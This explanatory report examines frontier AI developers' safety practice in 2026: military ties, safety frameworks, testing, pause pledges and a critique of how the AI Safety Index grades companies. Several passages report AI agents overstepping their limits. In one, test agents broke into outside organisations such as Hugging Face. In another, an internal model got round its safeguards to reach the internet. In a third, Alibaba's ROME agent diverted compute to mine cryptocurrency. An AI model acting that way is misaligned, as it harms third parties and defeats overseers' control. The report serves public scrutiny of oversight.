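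Neither study shows how people would have behaved in the same situations. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but their individual actions differed significantly, and the models could be more aggressive.

Models in such games face no real consequences, and small changes to the instructions can alter their choices. The studies also don't test the arrangement armed forces are most likely to adopt, in which an officer decides with a model's advice. The experiments on deference suggest that the advice would have considerable influence, but they involved identifying targets, a much simpler task than managing a crisis.

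### Which ties raise which risks

| Type of tie | Main risk | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Military priorities shape the research | Whether researchers may publish |
| Office and logistics use | Mistakes in routine work, and gradual expansion into operations | Whether the same system also supports planning |
| Cyber defence | Military units use the same tools to attack | Who can authorise offensive use |
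| Intelligence analysis on classified networks | Mass surveillance, and false or outdated information that ends up in target lists | Whether users can trace each claim to a dated source |
| Support for targeting | Wrongful deaths at a pace that defeats human review | Time for each decision, independent checks and reviews after strikes |
| Weapons development | Errors that nobody has time to correct | Failure rates in realistic tests, and whether a person can stop the weapon |

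The first three ties raise fairly modest risks as long as they remain separate from operations. Risk probably increases most when intelligence analysis starts to feed target lists, which can happen without any change to the contract. The error at Minab began in an intelligence database years before anyone chose a missile. A developer that supplies only analysis therefore can't assume it is far from the use of force.

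The danger of an arms race is hard to assign to a single row. A rival has more reason to respond in kind if it learns of faster targeting or new autonomous weapons than if it learns of office software, but governments keep most of the evidence secret.

Most of the responsibility for Minab lies with the US government, which controlled the data, the staffing and the decision to attack. A supplier's share depends on what it could reasonably have foreseen, and suppliers can foresee more now than they could in February. By the time the Pentagon announced its eight new agreements in May, news organisations had already reported the outdated intelligence and Maven's role in the campaign. If a similar strike involves a new supplier's model, that company will find it much harder than Anthropic did to argue that a promise of human approval seemed sufficient.

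## Examining an organisation's safety practice

Although Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, a developer can see what happens in its own laboratory, where it chooses which dangers to test for, how many people work on safeguards and who may stop a release. Outsiders can compare these choices by examining, in turn, each developer's safety framework, its tests, the resources it gives to safety, and the people who can hold its managers to account. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, so outsiders also need to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

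### Safety frameworks

By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found published safety frameworks at five of the nine developers it reviews: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The main things to look for in a framework are its thresholds, what the company must do when a model crosses one, and who can overrule that decision.

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the most detailed. The version that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two cover models that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons, one by significantly helping people with basic scientific training and the other by replacing the few experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The third covers models with enough access and cunning to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. The fourth covers models that automate research,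 especially AI research.

The research threshold is the most nearly numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI progress doubling in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one, would also count if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently. A normal year then brings a ninefold gain, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

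Even a threshold this specific leaves room for dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The doubling in Anthropic's policy is different because it concerns progress in overall ability, compared with the pace before AI contributed much to research.

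For each threshold, Anthropic lists measures it plans to take itself and more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers make a strong case that even a malicious chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes keeping logs of all critical development work and publishing risk reports. Anthropic tries to meet the industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

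OpenAI rates its models High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. A High rating requires adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, so crossing its top threshold led to stricter safeguards rather than a halt. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the same model could cross a threshold at OpenAI without crossing one at Anthropic.

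| Developer | Who decides | Main weaknesses that reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy | Few numerical thresholds; a pause pledge that depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | Its leaders, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group | Leaders can overrule the advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | No audit of the framework |
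| Meta | Its managers; the framework gives the board no power over releases | Undisclosed thresholds; weak treatment of chemical and biological risks |
| xAI | Nobody named | Crossing a threshold has no set effect on release |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Unknown | No published framework |

The institute's panel of seven outside experts identified the weaknesses. Frameworks change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so it is important to check which version applied when the company made a decision.

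### Testing

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. For example, a model can refuse a question about pathogens that it could answer. Careful testers therefore use a version trained without refusals and give it the software tools an attacker would have. This effort to find the most a model can do is called elicitation.

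The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of dangers, and one credited Anthropic with strong tests of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Google DeepMind reported its tests in less detail. Meta had increased its testing but left out manipulation. xAI's attempts to draw out its models' full abilities were weak, and it published no results from tests of AI research ability. The other four developers offered almost nothing to assess.

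None of the nine developers had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models under review. Such a trial compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. These trials are slow and expensive, but they measure what a model adds in practice much more directly than exam questions do.

The reviewers also found almost no truly independent checks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that outside testers finished only after staff had been using the model widely.

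That delay matters because a model can do damage before it is released. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But staff may use the model during that period, which begins only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion.

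### Resources

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

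The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, a fixed amount that would have been a shrinking share of a fast-growing total. OpenAI published neither its total compute nor how much the team used, so outsiders could not check the promise until insiders began to talk.

Developers have disclosed little more since then. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the summer of 2026. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that by the end of November it had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves are substantial, but readers can't judge what share of Anthropic's effort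 goes to safety without also knowing how many people worked on it before and how many work on everything else. The safety teams' share of computing is also unknown, because Anthropic earned no points for disclosing computing power or energy in the 2025 transparency index.

The evidence for the other developers is mostly about whether a safety team exists. The institute says Alibaba has two such teams, one for its Qwen models and one for the company's security. Z.ai also has a dedicated team. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

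Research output is easier to examine because companies publish papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have by far the longest publication records. One of the institute's reviewers objected to their reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". The objection is partly right, but a developer that detects deception in a model can decide not to release it. It would be more useful to know how often safety research changed a decision about a model, but companies rarely disclose this.

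### Accountability

Boards differ in how much power they have to stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to release a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. At OpenAI, the board's safety and security committee can halt a release, under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The institute could not establish who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the wishes of its executives.

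Anthropic also commissions an outside audit about once a year. The auditors check only whether the company followed its procedures, so a company could pass such an audit even if it had judged a risk badly.

Outside researchers with access to internal data can examine an organisation's safety judgements. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks,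 has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. After 11 weeks with internal data, METR said Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. Few outsiders could have discovered that on their own. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).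 The second reason is stronger, because a guide to faster progress would worsen the risk METR was studying.

Jacob Krell, a security consultant, doubts that six people can keep up with a leading laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Bank examiners also work for the state, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that both companies initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

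Employees may notice problems that visitors miss. Only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone raising safety concerns. Even the best policies contain little detail about how the company will investigate a report. Written policies also don't guarantee good treatment. The institute's reviewers cited retaliation complaints at Google DeepMind, an allegedly retaliatory dismissal at OpenAI, and retaliation against a woman who reported a sexual assault at Alibaba. They found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but staff there may have had nowhere to report a problem.

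### xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

xAI's framework contains some useful thresholds and analysis of threats. The company has had more trouble with ordinary safeguards, since the reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. A developer can write sensible rules about catastrophes and still fail to prevent a foreseeable abuse of its product.

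Mistral rejects the way the institute judges it. It told Axios that businesses using its open-weight models can build the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). A bank that runs a Mistral model can add its own filters, but those filters don't restrict a stranger who downloads the same model to attack the bank, so testing for dangerous capabilities before release is still necessary.

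Mistral and Z.ai had also promised to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all nine developers except Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the institute had found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

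In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed their own AI safety commitments, organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for weaknesses before release, protect data and be more transparent. They did not promise to set thresholds at which they would stop, which makes these commitments less demanding than the Seoul ones. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

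State rules have more force in China. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment required companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable, and models had to refuse at least 95% of the questions they were supposed to refuse.

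These rules serve some of the same purposes as a company framework, and a developer can't weaken them when a competitor pulls ahead. But they deal mainly with what a chatbot says, including political content, and much less with whether a model could help build a weapon or escape control. They also apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a model that only the company's staff use. The institute's reviewers called it "complete passivity" when a developer of very advanced AI leaves everything beyond these rules to the government.

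The three Chinese developers also differ from one another. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, has some procedures for responding to incidents and has built some safety research into its products. Alibaba did better than the reviewers expected on safety benchmarks and was fairly open about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek gave the reviewers very little to assess.

### Promises to pause

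The companies that signed in Seoul also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The pledge made no exception for competition. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, when it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's promise covered development and deployment.

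On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. The main commitment in the July version applies if Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Other commitments are meant to ensure that Anthropic follows its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Where none of these commitments apply, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

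Anthropic's main commitment may never apply, because it depends on having a significant lead. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is hard for any of them to be sure of one. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether it had crossed the threshold and how far ahead it was.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the least careful companies to set the pace, and may lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such policies never had to be ironclad to be useful, because any safety measure that companies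 widely practise can become a basis for regulation.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta changed their pledges in similar ways:

- **OpenAI** has said since April 2025 that it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the danger has really changed, announce the decision, and remain more protective than the competitor.
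- **Google DeepMind** said in 2024 that it would put development or deployment on hold, or take extra precautions, if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready. In 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same, because safeguards at one company do little good if the rest go without them. The institute's reviewers consider the original commitment effectively void.
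- **Meta** said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. The reviewers found that it had since weakened this pledge too.

Critics object that Anthropic presented its pledge as unconditional, whether or not they agree that a lone pause could be ineffective. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and argues that Anthropic could easily have written that condition into it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's promises.

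The argument against pausing alone is sound, but it was just as sound in 2023, when competition between AI companies was already obvious. Anthropic could have made a conditional promise from the start. Its unconditional promise earned trust from employees and policymakers that a weaker one probably would not have.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

The companies paused more visibly after weakening their pledges than they had before.

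| Period | Developer | What it delayed or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | The main training run for its next model, for at least six weeks |
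| Announced in November | Anthropic | General release of some newer models |

Most of the training pauses followed an accident. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic's summer pause came after two incidents the company had reported in late July. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. These pauses show that the companies will react to a visible failure, which is easier than stopping because of a warning from a test.

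Anthropic's latest delay is different, if its account is accurate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He said Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment, so that its models behave as intended. If the improvements aren't good enough in January, Anthropic plans to wait longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down but not stop.

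Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff can study the new model and use it for safety and security research. The rule therefore depends on Anthropic separating that work from capabilities research, and the two often overlap in practice.

Sceptics question whether the delay hurt Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. It also reports that the company had told investors, in its October listing documents, about a delay of more than a month. That is decent evidence that the delay is real, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in such a document. METR's staff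 at Anthropic might also be able to confirm the dates.

Anthropic didn't have to stop sales. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and continued small-scale research throughout the delay. OpenAI likewise withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A six-week delay is a meaningful sacrifice if competitors are only a few months apart, but it doesn't show whether a company would accept falling behind for a year.

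METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with a six-week delay, a company progressing at that rate would still be moving much faster than before. But METR collected its evidence between mid-August and late October, and Amodei first called for the industry to slow down on 12 September, so much of that progress probably resulted from decisions made before that call.

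*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, another blog post by thezvi, makes a deeper objection. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will pull others up to its standard. The post argues that a leader also pushes others to race faster, and that this is a bad trade if even the leader's standard is far too low. Nobody has measured either effect. If OpenAI and others adopt arrangements like METR's embedded staff, that would be an example of the first effect.

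### Agents that reached outside systems

Developers test a model's hacking skills in computer networks that are supposed to have no connection to real targets. In 2026, four American developers admitted that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. The table is based on the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer | Reported | Systems affected | How it came to light |
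|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the break-in; OpenAI later traced it to its own models |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | Unclear; Meta blamed a contractor's misconfigured test |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed it after The Wall Street Journal asked |

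Anthropic had switched off its models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how Claude would behave for a customer. They do show a failure of safety practice, because the closed network was the main protection left.

The number of incidents developers disclose is a poor basis for ranking them, because a company that runs more tests has more chances for something to go wrong, and one that reviews its records carefully will find more of the incidents that occurred. Anthropic's three organisations in 141,000 runs is one for every 47,000, but without similar figures from other developers, nobody can tell whether that rate is high or low. Outsiders also can't always identify the developer responsible for an incident. The research laboratory Transluce saw AI agents trying to break into a Canadian government website and thought their methods resembled those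 of OpenAI's agents, but was not confident enough to attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

The absence of xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek from the list is therefore weak evidence that they are safer. They may run fewer tests of this kind, or they may not have looked. An AI agent at Alibaba did act without permission, and the institute's reviewers thought the company had handled the incident properly.

How a company discovers and reports incidents is more informative than the total number. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, which is good practice, though noticing them as they happened would have been better. In OpenAI's case, the victim detected the attack before OpenAI had identified its own models as the source. Google disclosed its incident about four months after it happened, and only when a newspaper asked, so an observer could easily have mistaken its silence before September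 for a clean record.

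## Checking how safety ratings are made

Few people can examine nine developers in detail, so many rely on ratings that reduce a company's safety practice to a letter or a number. The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year, is one of the broadest. Its fourth edition came out in July 2026, and no newer one seems to have appeared by the end of November.

### How the institute produces the grades

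The institute's staff choose the companies and gather the evidence. For the 2026 summer edition, they started from a public ranking of models on 11 April and made sure to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. They kept DeepSeek although none of its models was then in the top ten. They collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The evidence came from company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey of the companies.

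Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which ones mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each of six domains, then gave the domains equal weight in the overall grade. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

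The domains are weighted equally but contain different numbers of indicators. Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities, has four, while Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally within each domain, a company's strategy for controlling such AI would make up 1/24 of its overall score, and its openness about system prompts would make up 1/60.

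| Developer | Overall | Change since winter 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | −0.03 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | −0.07 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
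| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | −0.24 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | −0.11 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | −0.52 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | −0.55 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | New | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

An A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The reviewers graded against absolute standards rather than on a curve, so the highest grade awarded, a C+, means that even the leading company fell well short of those standards.

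### How much the scores moved

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions, but its score fell by only 0.03, so the change in grade means very little. The July report gives the grade as C in its table but C+ in its text.

The scores at the bottom are much less stable than those at the top. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64 and DeepSeek 0.37. Anthropic's score has stayed within 0.03 points of 2.64 since then. DeepSeek's rose to 1.02 in winter and fell to 0.47 the following summer. DeepSeek's conduct probably did not improve and worsen that much within a year.

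Some of the movement in the ratings probably comes from changes to the index. The Future of Life Institute had eight reviewers and 35 indicators in winter. Two reviewers then left and one joined, and the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use. Each reviewer's grades are confidential, so outsiders can't separate the effect of new reviewers from the effect of changes in the developers' conduct.

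### An example with different weights

Readers can test how far the ranking depends on the weights by converting the published letters back into points. A C+ is worth 2.3, a B- 2.7, a D+ 1.3, a B 3.0 and a B+ 3.3. Anthropic's six domain grades therefore give:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The table repeats this calculation for all nine companies, first with six equally weighted domains and then with one domain left out.

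| Developer | Published score | Converted, six domains | Without Information Sharing | Without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
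| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

These figures are approximate because the letters are rounded. The institute also seems to round down rather than to the nearest letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- than to a C+, but appears as a C+. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's exact score for Risk Assessment as 2.54, which the institute also prints as a C+. All nine converted scores are therefore too low. (The same article puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, when it is the other way round, so it is worth checking press reports against the institute's own table.)

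In the converted scores, Alibaba passes Z.ai. The two have the same letters in every domain except Governance, where Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. An F can stand for any score from zero to just under 0.7, so rounding may have lowered Z.ai's score there much more than Alibaba's. The reversal shows how little separates the two companies, but it doesn't show that the institute got the order wrong. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them had raised Alibaba's grade there from F to D-, its overall score would have risen by about 0.017, more than the published gap of 0.01.

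Leaving out Information Sharing lowers every score but does not change the order of the converted scores. Leaving out Current Harms moves xAI from seventh to fifth, because xAI has an F in that domain while Z.ai and Alibaba each have a C-. The top four stay in the same order whichever domain is left out.

The order of the top three is even more robust. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, so no weighting of these grades could put OpenAI above Anthropic or Google DeepMind above OpenAI. The unrounded scores allow one small exception. OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic in Risk Assessment, so it could come first if that domain counted for far more than the others.

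This test covers only the weights between domains. It doesn't check whether the grades are right, or how the results would change if reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain differently. The six domain grades also aren't independent, because the same small panel assigned them using evidence the same staff had gathered. If the panel overrated a company in general, the company would still score well with a domain removed.

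### Who answered the survey

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey and ranked in the bottom four. In winter, too, the five companies that answered took the top five places. Meta has since started answering and risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI has stopped answering and fallen from fourth to seventh.

Careful companies may be more willing to answer the survey. Meta also published a new safety framework in April 2026, and xAI faced reports about Grok's sexual images, so both companies' ratings had other reasons to change. But answering can also raise a company's rating directly, because it gives reviewers more evidence and because returning the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. If that indicator counted for a tenth of the domain, the difference between an A and an F on it would change the overall score by about 0.07 points. Z.ai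 answered the survey and Alibaba did not, which alone could explain why Z.ai scored higher.

The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It says it chose indicators for which meaningful evidence exists. Even so, a low score may mean only that reviewers had little evidence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the growing response to the survey showed companies care. Participation has risen since the first edition, but it has stayed at five companies since winter, even though the index now covers nine instead of eight.

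The survey evidence also contains at least one apparent mistake. During a training run, an Alibaba agent called ROME opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mine cryptocurrency. A firewall, not the research team, detected this. In its evidence on the incident, the institute credits Alibaba with emergency drills and a tested ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours, citing a survey answer. But Alibaba never returned the survey, so the answer probably came from another company. All the reviewers received this evidence, which may have contributed to their favourable view of Alibaba's response.

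### Documents and conduct

Reviewers can read a safety framework, but they rarely see how managers use it. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B- in July. Between the two editions, Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, which one reviewer wrote had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The higher grade may still be fair because the framework is detailed, but someone who saw only the grade would not learn that the pledge had been weakened.

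The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. Current Harms depends more on how models behave, but much of the evidence for it comes from benchmarks. The institute treats those results as a floor because the benchmarks don't measure harms such as the erosion of users' independent thinking.

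The cut-off date of 3 June also excludes a good deal of conduct. The developers disclosed their agents' break-ins at outside organisations after that date, and most of the pauses of 2026 came later too, so the index doesn't measure how well a company handled either. The institute also assessed some companies on models that are now out of date, including V3.2 for DeepSeek and Opus 4.7 for Anthropic.

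Chinese companies' grades also partly reflect the law. In its winter report, the Future of Life Institute said that rules on labelling content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators. For each domain, the institute gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules so that they don't judge the companies by American habits of voluntary disclosure. This makes the comparison fairer, but readers can't tell from Alibaba's score what the company would do without those rules.

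### The reviewers and the institute

Axios points out that several reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The index grades companies partly on their attitude to safety laws. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

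Those concerns probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. Without the Existential Safety domain, all nine companies' converted scores would rise, with Anthropic's going from 2.55 to 2.80, but their order would stay the same. This is only a partial check, because a reviewer who worries about extreme risks may also grade the other domains more severely. A panel more concerned with privacy or discrimination might also choose different evidence.

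The institute also campaigns on the issues it rates. It announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and it states in its two-page summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute). One Information Sharing indicator records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The website that hosts *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists the statement among the institute's projects. A company can therefore gain credit for supporting one of the institute's campaigns.

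Outside experts do all the scoring, which is the institute's main protection against bias. But the institute chooses the experts, the indicators and the evidence. Its advocacy is a reason to check the evidence rather than dismiss the grades, and much of that evidence comes with links to the original documents.

### Other ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. Its 2025 ratings used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company got 0% on any criterion its framework didn't mention, and 100% if it had carried out the measures in an exemplary way.

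AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, instead scores what companies do in several categories, such as sharing information about risks and planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon (Stein-Perlman, 2025). The table compares the three ratings in July 2025, when all three had figures for the same five companies.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall | SaferAI, frameworks | Stein-Perlman, risk information | Stein-Perlman, planning |
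|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 35% | 35% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 33% | 32% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 20% | 13% | 26% |
| xAI | 1.23 | 18% | 28% | 0% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 22% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic came first in every column except planning, where Google DeepMind led. Meta's best result was in SaferAI's ratings, because they cover only the written framework. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored fairly low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. A rating of frameworks is more useful for learning what a company has promised than for judging its research.

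SaferAI later examined 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median but still far below SaferAI's standard.

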